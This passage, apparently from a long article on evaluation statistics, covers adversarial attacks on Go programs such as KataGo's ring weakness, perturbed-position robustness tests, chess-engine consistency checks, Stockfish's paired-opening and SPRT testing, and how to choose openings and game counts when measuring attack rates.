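KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. In May 2024 the project began releasing a larger, 28-block type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run it without extra engineering work. KataGo's news page records a strong new network of this type on 22 March 2026, which a contributor trained with a new optimiser, mostly on KataGo's public data. By August 2026, KataGo also supported transformer networks, which are reportedly much stronger for the same amount of computation.

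No published test seems to have set a trained adversary against any of these networks, or against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The original adversary would probably do badly against networks trained on KataGo's data, which has included ring positions for years, but how a retrained attacker would do is unknown. The vision transformer's 78% is an uncertain guide to KataGo's transformers, because Tseng and colleagues trained theirs without KataGo's special positions.

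## Go programs tested on many slightly altered positions

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from finished games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program now chose a losing move or misjudged who was ahead. This method doesn't require playing out any games or training a new attacker for each program, which takes a lot of computation.

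In one example, black can capture a large white group, and KataGo with 50 visits finds the move. When two pointless stones are added far from the fight, KataGo gives up the capture to rescue four of its own stones, a mistake that an amateur can see.

### Which stones make no difference

Nobody can calculate the true winner of most Go positions, so the team used a strong program as an examiner. This was KataGo's 40-block network with 800 simulations, which are practically the same as visits. Write s for the original position, s′ for the altered one and V for the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the player to move will win. An altered position had to pass these checks:

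1. The same player is to move in s and s′. A single added stone therefore comes with a pass by the other side, and a pair consists of one black and one white stone.
2. The examiner's estimate barely changes: |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.
3. In a pair, each stone on its own also changes the estimate by at most 0.1. Otherwise two valuable stones could cancel each other out, and a person would struggle to see that the position was still equivalent.
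4. Each stone lies in an area that already clearly belongs to one player, where a move usually wastes a turn.

The added stones might also mislead the examiner, since it can share a network with the program under test. The team therefore gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. The examiner evaluated s′ both directly and after that move, then kept the estimate that was higher for the player to move in s′. This lets KataGo running 800 simulations detect errors by KataGo running fewer.

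### Who decides that the program is wrong

The examiner also evaluates the program's answers. The program's estimate for an altered position counts as wrong if it is at least 0.5 away from the examiner's, while its estimate for the original position is within 0.15. Its move in the altered position counts as wrong if it lowers the winning chances by at least 0.5, while its move in the original lowers them by at most 0.15. The original move must also still be good in the altered position, and the new move must already have been bad in the original, so a person can compare the two moves directly.

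Three amateurs checked 100 random examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They could confirm all of the program's wrong moves when it played without search, but only 70% when it searched, because the remaining mistakes were subtler. For some of the errors at higher visit counts, the examiner's judgment is therefore the only evidence.

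### How the search avoids trying everything

An average game still had about 600,000 altered positions after the team excluded unclear positions and meaningful moves. Running the examiner on all of them would have taken far too long.

One shortcut is to work backwards from the end of the game. A point that is worth playing at move 200 was probably also worth playing at move 199, so the search can usually rule it out without asking the examiner again. The other shortcut follows from the triangle inequality. If v is the estimate of the program under test, any altered position that counts as a wrong estimate must satisfy

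|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already calculated V(s), so the search can get the left side with only one quick evaluation by the tested program. If the gap is below 0.4, the position can't qualify and the search drops it. This removed more than 99% of the candidates without losing any real errors. The whole method was usually over a hundred times faster than examining every position.

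### How many games contained a mistake

The team tested four programs on 99 games by AlphaGo programs and top professionals, plus amateur games from the Go server FOX. The table shows the share of games in which the team found a mistake by adding at most two stones, with the program not using search. The stricter columns require an error of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

| Program | Wrong estimate | Wrong estimate, stricter | Wrong move | Wrong move, stricter |
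|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

Search helped, but only at the top of the range tested. The team ran KataGo with more simulations on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| KataGo's simulations | Games with a wrong estimate | Games with a wrong move |
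|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 5 | 18 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 18 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 25 | 17 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 50 | 11 of 19 (58%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |

The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate of losing moves at 50 simulations, but the detailed results give that figure as the rate of wrong estimates. The difference hardly matters with so few games, because the exact 95% interval for 13 of 19 (68%) is 43% to 87%, which includes 58%.

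Fifty simulations is also very little search. Lan and colleagues published no success rates for searches with more simulations, and the rate might be close to zero at the settings people normally use.

The results also depend on which games are used. In a test on 20 games in which KataGo had played a much weaker opponent, adding a single stone never produced a losing move. When one side is far ahead, either player can make a bad move without changing who is winning.

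### A percentage of games, not of positions

The denominator in these rates is games. A game counts as a success if the search finds one mistake anywhere among its hundreds of thousands of altered positions, so a high rate is compatible with very rare mistakes. Suppose each of 600,000 positions had the same small, independent probability q of producing one. The chance of at least one in the game would be

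1 − (1 − q)^600,000

A q of about one in 520,000 would be enough to reach 68%. The real average is probably higher, because mistakes cluster in some games, but it could still be very small.

The number of positions the search had to try is more informative than the success rate. The search found wrong estimates by CGI, KataGo and ELF OpenGo in 100% of games, but it tried an average of 40 positions per game for CGI, 6,152 for KataGo and 11,108 for ELF OpenGo. Measured this way, KataGo was easier to push into a wrong estimate than the weaker ELF OpenGo, although it was the hardest of the four programs to push into a wrong move.

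Unlike an attack rate, a success in this test shows only that the program has a flaw near some position in the game. A program could have a flaw near every game ever played and still never lose, if no opponent could reach those positions. A search around ordinary professional games might also miss KataGo's ring weakness, which opponents can exploit, because adding two stones to settled territory won't create a large ring.

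Counting games rather than positions avoids treating related positions as independent. Consecutive positions from one game share almost all their stones, and a single unresolved fight can last for dozens of moves, so a program that misjudges the fight at move 150 will probably misjudge it at move 152 as well. A tester who counted positions would have to treat each game as a group, like each opening in the ResTNet test. With 50 positions from each of 99 games and a correlation of 0.2 within games, the design effect would be 10.8, and the 4,950 positions would provide about as much information as 460 independent ones.

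The same problem arises when researchers split positions into training and test sets, because the test set could contain near-copies of training positions. To prevent this, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), which trains models on positions that KataGo has evaluated, takes at most eight positions from any game and puts them all in the same set.

### The dispute over realistic positions

Wang and colleagues raise two objections to this design. First, KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the stones, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move, which would hardly ever happen in play. Second, an attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would not need subtle ones, since it could make KataGo resign.

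The history explains some of the errors. Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks rely heavily on the last move, so they averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of the history, one of which ended with moves from the real game. Without search, the number of games with a losing move fell from 16 to 11 of 19 when they added one stone, but only from 19 to 17 when they could add two. The odd history still accounted for half of each average, so this doesn't show how many errors would remain without it.

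The objection about forced moves is right if the test is meant to simulate an attack. Lan and colleagues concede that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. But in another version of their abstract, their purpose is to find out whether such programs learn basic knowledge that applies to "any legal state". A person who understands why a group is dead will still understand it after someone adds a useless stone in the corner, however the stone got there.

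Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, develop this reply into a distinction between champions and experts. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in any legal position. They illustrate this with Nim, in which players take counters from heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there is one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, because the players then take the hundred single counters in turn and the first player gets the last one. A program that has memorised only this move is a champion. But if it takes over midway through a game, with the heap of two still there, it has to work out whether the number of other heaps is odd or even, which it may never have learned to do.

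Altered positions test for expertise, while game results measure something closer to champion play. A lack of expertise can also matter in real games. Zhou and Riis describe an unaltered position from a game between the chess programs Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, where Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.

A tester can also avoid artificial positions by using ones that other competent players have reached. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) did this with simulated robots, switching from one trained controller to another in the middle of a successful run. On a humanoid robot, controllers trained with a common method called PPO failed in 3.9% of their own runs but in 81.6% of handovers from other PPO controllers. The starting positions were manageable, since the first controller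 had gone on to do well from them. A Go version could start from positions that other strong programs had reached and gone on to win.

### Chess tests that do count positions

Chess allows a cleaner kind of alteration, because the rules themselves guarantee that some positions are equivalent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If two equivalent positions get very different evaluations, at least one must be wrong, and no examiner is needed to establish that. These are true rates per position:

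| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions tested | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

At a rate of 0.09%, a test of 600,000 positions should produce about 540 failures. A search like the one in Go would therefore find a flaw almost every time, even though the rate is far below the 68% for Go.

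More search reduced the failures slowly. Eight times as many visits cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so halving them takes roughly two to four times as much search. At 1,600 visits, random boards produced a gap above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the boards with the largest gaps, raised this to 0.2–0.5%. When an algorithm searches for failures, the rate it finds therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the program.

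The rotated boards in that test were synthetic, and there is good evidence that synthetic positions can inflate the results. For *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier test of Stockfish that had used many random positions and looked only ten half-moves ahead, and they found the same inconsistencies under the same conditions. But when they had Stockfish search 20 half-moves deep on 21,000 positions from games on the chess site Lichess, reflecting the board clearly changed the evaluation in only 3.4% of cases, averaged across the thresholds they tried, and almost never by more than 0.3 pawns.

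Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the differences always disappeared with enough search. They conclude that this is a normal feature of the search and not a bug. That seems fair for Stockfish, but it doesn't apply to KataGo's ring error, which persisted after a billion visits in some positions.

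More recent tests have mostly examined language models and similar networks rather than game engines. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had six language models evaluate chess positions and found that even the most consistent one rated only 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs within three pawns of each other. Such models are weak evaluators, so this result is weak evidence about specialised programs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) comes closer to meeting the objection about forced moves. Its attackers play only legal moves, searching for a sequence after which a chess-playing network will reply with an illegal one. No later study seems to have repeated the search for meaningless stones in Go, either on KataGo's newer networks or at high visit counts.

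## Chess engine tests: each opening played twice with colours reversed

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, look for improvements so small that the effect of the opening could easily hide them. Their tests measure playing strength against an earlier version of the program, not resistance to an opponent built to find its mistakes. A version could pass every test and still be exploitable, just as the stronger of the two AlphaZero versions was easier to attack. But the project has worked on separating small differences from the luck of the opening for much longer than the Go researchers have, and some of its methods apply here too.

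Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system, uses computing time lent by volunteers to play each proposed version against the current one. It reports results in Elo, a rating scale. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) gives the expected score of a player rated D Elo points above an opponent as 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%. A successful change to Stockfish is often worth about one Elo point, which means an expected score of 50.14%.

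### Why the openings favour White

Two strong chess programs usually draw from an even position, and draws give little evidence of which is stronger. In August 2021 Fishtest therefore switched to openings in which White has a clear advantage. Stefan Pohl, who compiled them, expected the share of draws to fall from around 90% to around 50% (Pohl, 2021, *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*). From such a position, the slightly better program has a realistic chance of winning with White, or of drawing with Black where the other program would lose.

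An opening can also give White too large an advantage. If White wins no matter who plays it, each program wins once, and the pair of games separates them no better than two draws would. Pohl (2020, *Unbalanced Human Openings released*) looked for the best level by running trial tournaments between four Stockfish versions, using openings from human games that another engine had evaluated. As White's advantage grew from about half a pawn to a full pawn, draws fell from 62.7% to 41.5%. The rating gap between the versions was widest, at 163 points, when the advantage was 0.8 to 0.9 pawns. But the gap was never below 147 points, and each tournament had only 1,500 games, so the exact position of the peak could be due to chance.

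Some of the openings in use are probably too one-sided. PavelChess, in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, played two copies of Stockfish against each other from 500 of them, giving one copy twice as much search. The copy with more search still lost 122 of the 1,000 games, so in about a quarter of the openings the side with the worse position lost even with twice the search. These openings waste games but don't favour either version.

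The Stockfish project compares sets of openings by playing the current version of the engine against itself with a time handicap for one side. Its *Fishtest faq* recommends a 30% handicap and 60,000 games, and reports that unbalanced openings are clearly better by this test. Playing against an older version would be misleading because the developers kept the changes that did well on the current openings.

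### Five possible scores for a pair

The problem with unbalanced openings is that they favour the program playing White. In one set of 120,000 games that Pohl ran from such openings, White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%. White's average score was 74%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 186 points, whereas Fishtest is used to detect differences of one point.

Fishtest plays every opening twice, with the programs swapping colours for the second game. The new version scores 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points across the two games. Fishtest calculates the variance from these pair scores (the pentanomial model) instead of from single wins, draws and losses (the trinomial model).

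Suppose a new version plays ten openings against the old one:

| New version's result with White, then Black | Points | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Win, loss | 1 | 5 |
| Draw, draw | 1 | 1 |
| Win, draw | 1½ | 3 |
| Draw, loss | ½ | 1 |

It has won 8 games, drawn 6 and lost 6, for 11 points out of 20, or 55%. The variance of single games around that average is

(8 × 0.45² + 6 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.55²) / 20 = 0.1725

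and the standard error is √(0.1725 / 20), or 9.3 percentage points. Now take each pair's average score per game, which is 0.5 in six pairs, 0.75 in three and 0.25 in one. The variance is

(6 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.20² + 1 × 0.30²) / 10 = 0.0225

and the standard error is √(0.0225 / 10), or 4.7 points. The games are the same and so is the average, but the margin of error is half as wide. In the first calculation, the five pairs in which White won both games count as ten wildly varying results. In the second, they count as five level ones.

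Real tests show a similar saving. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), a web page that copies the log entry for a change to Stockfish, includes a test of 139,242 games at a very slow time limit. The new version won 36,650 games, lost 36,248 and drew the rest, a gain of 1.0 Elo. It scored 0 points in 13 pairs, 0.5 in 13,245, 1 in 42,711, 1.5 in 13,631 and 2 in 21. Counting single games gives a margin of ±1.3 Elo, which would leave it unclear whether the version had improved. Counting pairs gives ±0.8, and the first method would need 2.7 times as many games to reach that precision.

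An opening that helps the new version in one game of a pair hurts it in the other, so the design effect is below 1, whereas it was above 1 for the ResTNet openings. The correlation between paired games in the August test was about −0.63, so the design effect for two games was about 1 − 0.63, or 0.37.

Even openings that look balanced produce some of this correlation. Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found that pairing lowered the variance by about 15% with the openings Fishtest used at the time. In the same discussion, Kai Laskos got 9% with the openings that Stockfish rated most even. Laskos also ran 100 games from each of 100 openings. The results had a standard deviation of 77 Elo across openings. Chance in the games alone would give about 30, so the true standard deviation between openings was about 70 (the variances subtract, as with the Go openings).

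Measuring the bias of every opening separately would take a very large number of games. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), which uses deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, found no reliable difference between 270 games that began with the pawn move 1.d3 and 2,430 that began with other moves. Playing each opening twice with colours reversed makes it unnecessary to measure the bias, because it largely cancels.

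### When to stop a test

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which compares two hypotheses about the new version. For example, H₀ might be that it gains nothing and H₁ that it gains 2 points. After each batch of games, the test updates the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln( probability of the results under H₁ / probability of the results under H₀ )

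Good results push the LLR up and poor ones push it down. The test accepts the change if the LLR reaches an upper limit and rejects it if it reaches a lower one:

upper limit = ln( (1 − β) / α )  lower limit = ln( β / (1 − α) )

α is the chance of accepting a change if H₀ is exactly true, and β is the chance of rejecting it if H₁ is exactly true. With both at 5%, the limits are ±ln 19, or about ±2.94.

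Any series of results that reaches the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Such series have a total probability of about 95% under H₁, so their total under H₀ is at most about 95% / 19, or 5%. This holds whenever the test stops, so checking after every pair does not raise the chance of wrongly accepting H₁ above that bound. If the true gain lies between the two hypotheses, the test may accept either one.

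An ordinary significance test offers no such protection. Its 5% error rate assumes that the tester sets the number of games beforehand and checks the result only once. If two versions are equally strong and the tester checks at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first result that looks significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With twenty checks it is about 25%, and if the tester keeps checking with no limit on the number of games it approaches 100%, because random variation will eventually push the score past the significance threshold.

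*Statistical Minefields with Version Testing* (Rollason, 2008) describes a games company's test of nine versions of a program. The version leading after 64 games each finished eighth after 288. It had won 11 of its first 16 games, which by the usual calculation gave it a 93% chance of being better than average. Picking the leader out of nine explains part of that error, but stopping early would have left the mistake uncorrected. The article still suggests ending a test between two versions once the confidence is high enough, which inflates the error rate.

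The actual calculation on Fishtest is a generalised SPRT. It has to estimate the probabilities of the five pair scores from the games themselves, so the error rates are approximate. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the hypotheses are in normalised Elo, which divides the gain in score by the standard deviation of a game's score. The expected length of a test then depends only on the hypotheses and not on how many draws the openings produce. For small differences, the LLR is close to

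n × (t₁ − t₀) × ( t − (t₀ + t₁) / 2 )

where n is the number of games, t is the measured gain divided by the standard deviation, and t₀ and t₁ are the values of t under the two hypotheses. One unit of t is about 347 points of normalised Elo. In the August test, the gain was 0.00144 and the standard deviation, from the pairs, was 0.220, so t was 0.00656. The hypotheses were 0 and 2 points, which makes t₀ zero and t₁ 0.00576. The formula gives 2.95, the same as the logged value and just over the limit.

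### Current settings

A normal change must pass a short test and then a long one, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, which the project last edited in January 2026. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses, and log entries from 2026 show the same ones:

| Test | Time for the game, plus time per move | H₀ | H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 s + 0.1 s | 0 | 2 |
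| Long | 60 s + 0.6 s | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, short and long | as above | −1.75 | 0.25 |

The last row is for changes that make the code simpler. These only have to show that they probably do no real harm.

A change with no effect has a 5% chance of passing the short test and about a 1% chance of passing the long one, so it should pass both about once in 1,700 attempts. Submitting many variants of one idea makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the project advises developers to stop after four or five.

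The number of games a test needs varies widely. The guide's example, a simplification, needed 38,008 games in the short test and 91,232 in the long one. A change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026) needed 677,344 games in the short test and 46,470 in the long one. When the true gain is halfway between the two hypotheses, a test takes about 260,000 games on average.

That April change scored about 0.6 Elo in its short test, which used a huge number of games, and 2.5 in its long test, which used far fewer. The second figure is probably too high, because a change that passes a test quickly has often benefited from luck. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the estimates for accepted changes are biased for this reason, and their sum usually exceeds the total gain the project later measures in a separate match. Choosing the best of many checkpoints and reporting the score that got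 it chosen produces the same bias.

Results also depend on thinking time, just as KataGo's depend on the number of visits. The neural network in the August entry failed a simplification test at a short time limit after 376,800 games, but passed at two much longer time limits. The developers adopted it because its better evaluations outweighed its lower speed in long games.

### How Stockfish 19 states its gain

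In September 2026 the Stockfish project announced that version 19 gains "up to 44" Elo points over version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. A gain of 44 points corresponds to an average score of about 56%. The project counts a pair as won if the program scores at least 1½ points from the two games.

The two figures are compatible. If half the pairs were level and the rest were decided 1½ to ½, with three wins for every loss, the average score would be 56.25%, or 44 Elo. If only a fifth were level, the same three-to-one ratio would give 70 Elo, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the rating gain. The release entry in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) links the two claims to different test runs, and "up to" suggests that 44 is the best of several results. Version 18 had gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, with Stockfish reporting four times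 as many pairs won as lost. The difference between 44 and 46 is too small to show that progress slowed.

### The same programs on different openings

The size of an advantage depends on the openings even when the programs and their thinking time stay the same. Stockfish's *Useful data* compares versions 17 and 14 over 35,840 pairs from each of two sets, at the long time limit:

| Openings | Pairs version 17 won | Level pairs | Pairs version 17 lost | Elo gain |
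|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 | 164 |
| Balanced | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 | 72 |

With this many games, chance explains almost none of the gap between 164 and 72. The project suggests comparing pairs won with pairs lost instead, giving double weight to 2–0 results and putting the ratio on a logarithmic scale. This gives 221 and 205, which are much closer. At the short time limit the two figures are 185 and 155, so the measure reduces but does not remove the dependence on the openings.

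In Go, the choice of openings may also change which program looks better. The KataGo project trained a special network for the 9 by 9 board, starting its training games from many positions, including known blind spots. The release notes, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, report that this network sometimes came out as much as 200 Elo stronger than the main network in fast games from a diverse set of forced openings, which corresponds to an expected score of 76%. But they caution that the figure depends heavily on the mixture of openings, because the result in any one family of openings depends on which program happens to know the best play. It can even happen that one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

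Starting games without a preset opening would not avoid the problem, since the programs would repeat a few favourite openings. More search would also shrink the gain, because both networks would approach perfect play and draw more often. The notes don't list the openings or the number of games, so "up to 200 Elo" is best read as the high end of several informal tests.

### What carries over to a trap

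Colour reversal works in chess because both programs have the same task and each plays the favoured side once. In an attack test, the two sides have different roles. If the victim's stones already form a ring in the opening, exchanging colours gives the ring to the adversary and leaves the victim to attack it. The adversary plays ordinary Go badly, so almost any strong program should win the reversed game, whether or not it could have saved the ring when playing the other side.

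Averaging the two games would only dilute the attack rate. If 10R and R3(RRT) won all their reversed games, their attack rates would fall from 70% and 24% to 35% and 12%. The difference between them would halve, and the test would need twice as many games. Alternating colours does make sense when games start from an empty board, where the adversary can try to build a trap with either colour.

A tester can instead swap the colour of every stone, so that the victim still has the ring. This would be a good check on the odd pattern in the ResTNet results, where R3(RRT)'s advantage was twice as large with black as with white. The swap would give White's compensation for moving second to the other side, but a few points rarely matter when capturing a ring decides the game by fifty or more.

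Two victims can still be compared on the same openings, as 10R and R3(RRT) were, because both face the same adversary and the same trap and defend the same side. Pairing may reduce the variance much less than in chess, though. It cut the variance by 16% for those two networks, compared with 63% in the August Stockfish test.

A sequential test could also compare two victims against a fixed attacker, for instance to check whether a new version has become worse at a known trap. But each step would have to use a new opening. Counting 30 replays of one opening as 30 steps would greatly overstate the evidence, and the 5% error rates would no longer hold. Finding enough new openings is easy in chess, where one of the older sets had 40,456 positions, but hard with the 24 published ring openings.

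## How many openings and how many games to play

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two Go programs is better at escaping the cyclic attack. The attacker is fixed, and there is enough computing time for 720 games against each program, as in the ResTNet test. The developer must choose how many openings to use and how many games to play from each. The ResTNet results can guide that choice because they give estimates of how much the attack rate varies between openings and how much luck affects each game.

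### Spreading 720 games

With t openings and n games in total, divided equally, the variance of the average attack rate is

σ_b² / t + σ_w² / n

For 10R, the between-opening variance σ_b² is about 0.051 and the within-opening variance σ_w² is about 0.160. If n stays at 720, using more openings shrinks the first term and doesn't change the second.

| Openings | Games from each | Standard error of 10R's attack rate | Smallest detectable difference |
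|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 4.9 points | 15.4 points |
| 72 | 10 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| 144 | 5 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 240 | 3 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| 720 | 1 | 1.7 | 6.5 |

The last column is the smallest true difference between 10R and R3(RRT) that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting if both played the same openings. With only 24 openings, even an unlimited number of games would not bring 10R's standard error below 4.6 points.

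Playing one game from each of 720 openings also makes the ordinary standard error formula, √(p(1−p)/n), correct. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) prove this in *Seeding for Success* for card and board games that begin with a random shuffle or layout. If every game has a fresh random start, its result is a win or loss with average probability p, so its variance is p(1−p) however much the starts differ. The formula fails when games share a start. The proof covers wins and losses but not winning margins, which would vary more.

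### Openings needed to detect ten points

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Miller gives a formula for the number of test items, which here becomes

t = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of games each victim plays from each opening, and δ is the difference to detect. σ_A² and σ_B² are the two victims' within-opening variances, both about 0.160. ω² is the variance across openings of the true difference between the victims, about 0.0615 for the two ResTNet networks. For a ten-point difference and five games per opening, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0615 + 0.032 + 0.032) / 0.01, which rounds up to 99 openings.

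| Games per opening | Openings, same for both victims | Games per victim | Openings per victim, if the two sets differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 1,710 | 68 |
| 5 | 99 | 495 | 110 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 311 |

With 24 openings, the ResTNet design would have had a little over a 40% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. That was enough for the 46-point difference it found, but the same design would be a poor way to compare two similar programs. The required number of openings is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a five-point difference takes four times as many openings as detecting a ten-point one.

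These figures assume that the openings are a random sample of the kind of opening that matters, and that games from the same opening are independent given that opening. They also use variances from networks with attack rates of 70% and 24%. Results vary more when the attack rate is between 40% and 60%. At true rates of 45% and 55%, with one game per opening and no benefit from pairing, the test would need about 390 openings instead of 300.

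The same openings are probably hard for two versions of the same program, which makes pairing more useful. If both versions had 10R's variances and their true rates had a correlation of 0.8 across openings, the test would need 25 openings instead of 57 at 30 games per opening. At one game per opening, it would still need 268 openings, because pairing can't remove the luck in single games.

The variances are rough estimates from 24 openings, so the first row's figure of 57 openings could be anything from about 35 to 112. It is sensible to run a small pilot with the actual victims or add a generous reserve, but measuring each opening's rate precisely beforehand would be wasteful. Goodman and colleagues point out that learning the distribution of their random starts took far more games than the comparison it was meant to improve.

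### The price of a new opening

If openings cost nothing, one game from each would always be the most efficient design. In practice, someone has to produce each opening and check that a competent player could still hold the position. Minimising the total cost for a given precision, with two victims and the variances above, gives

K ≈ 1.6 × √(cost of one opening / cost of one game)

If adding an opening takes the same resources as playing ten games, it is efficient to play five games per victim. Playing thirty would be efficient only if adding an opening took the same resources as about 350 games.

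New openings for the cyclic attack should be fairly easy to produce, because the original adversary wins almost all its games against undefended KataGo from the empty board, so nearly every game supplies a ring position. The developer needs a fixed rule for where to cut each game and should take openings from games against several programs, because a set made only from KataGo's games is hardest for programs that play like KataGo. Black and white should each have the ring in half the openings, because the ResTNet results show an odd pattern by colour.

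For this evaluation, it would be reasonable to use 99 openings and play five games per victim from each, for 990 games in all. Using the whole budget of 1,440 games would allow 144 openings and reduce the detectable difference to about eight points.

### When 30 games from one opening are worth it

Five games per opening help estimate an average, but they give little information about a particular opening. If a victim had a true loss rate of 24% from every opening, it would still, by chance, lose at least three of its five games from about nine of the 99 openings. With 30 games per opening, it would almost never lose at least 60% from any of them.

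A developer looking for weak spots can therefore work in two stages. In the first, they play a few games from each of many openings, because a small set may not contain the weakness. If the victim can't handle 2% of openings, they need about 150 openings for a 95% chance of including one of these. In the second stage, they play perhaps 30 new games from each opening that looked bad, and estimate its rate from the new games only.

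Which openings are weak may also depend on how much the program searches. Goodman and colleagues tested 200 random shuffles of several card games, with 1,000 games per shuffle at each of several thinking times. In Dominion, for 17% of shuffles, the first player's win rate at a middle thinking time was either clearly above or clearly below the rates at both neighbouring times, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Something similar could happen in Go, so it would be worth replaying the weak openings at other visit counts.

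Playing many games per opening also makes sense when a developer tests every update on the same openings, because the only random error then comes from variation between games.

### A victim that never loses

A well-defended victim might win every game in the test. After 300 independent games without a loss, the upper 95% limit on the loss rate is about 1%, by the rule of three. If the games come in groups and so aren't independent, the limit can be much higher.

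In the extreme case, the victim always wins from some openings and always loses from the others, so thirty games from one opening would give no more information than one. Ten openings without a loss would still be compatible with losing from 26% of all openings, since the chance of seeing no losses would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. A more moderate assumption is that loss rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with the same correlation between games from the same opening as in 10R's results.

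| How the 300 games were divided | Upper limit with correlation 0.24 | Upper limit if each opening is always won or always lost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 openings, 1 game each | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 60 openings, 5 games each | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 openings, 30 games each | 3.8% | 25.9% |

A test with no losses cannot be used to estimate the correlation, so the middle column relies on a value taken from elsewhere. Only the design with 300 separate openings avoids this problem. All these limits apply only to the attacker tested, and a retrained one may win far more often.

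### Copies and near-copies

The easiest way to get more openings is to make several from each source game, by cutting it at different moves or rotating the board, but these openings are not independent. Miller reports a similar case from language-model testing. MGSM, a set of school maths problems, has 250 questions in ten languages, or 2,500 items in all. Grouping the translations of each question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

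In Go, suppose a developer makes 240 openings by cutting each of 24 games at ten points, and 80% of the between-opening variance lies between the source games. With three games played on each opening, the standard error for 10R would be 4.4 points, not the 2.1 in the first table. It is best to take one opening per source game. If several openings come from the same game, the analysis should group the results by source game.

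If two games are identical because both programs reused the same random seed (the number that starts a program's random generator), the developer should count only one. If the seeds differed and the programs happened to play the same moves, both games should count, because removing one would make common lines of play look rarer than they are. Goodman and colleagues checked their set-up by fixing every seed and confirming that the games came out identical. They note that a time limit can make this check fail, because a busy computer may search less in the same time.

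### Openings that a victim has trained on

A victim that trained on the test openings may do well on them without having become much better at similar positions. A known attack can quickly become less useful as a test, as KataGo's history shows. After David Wu first added ring positions to KataGo's training, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply. Tseng and colleagues found that a later cyclic adversary's win rate fell faster once KataGo trained on that adversary's positions.

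To test whether a victim has learned the published openings individually, researchers can use the same attacker and cutting rule to generate new openings after the victim's training has ended. Rotating or reflecting the published openings is not enough, because a network that learned a position will often handle its mirror image too. If the victim does much worse on the new openings, it has probably learned the old ones individually. If it does equally well on both, it may have learned to handle everything this attacker does, and only openings from a different adversary can show whether the improvement extends to other adversaries.

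That comparison is possible only if the developer keeps some openings private. Publishing openings allows others to repeat the test, but the openings can then end up in future training data. One compromise is to publish the procedure and most of the openings and keep the rest private.

### Unequal conditions

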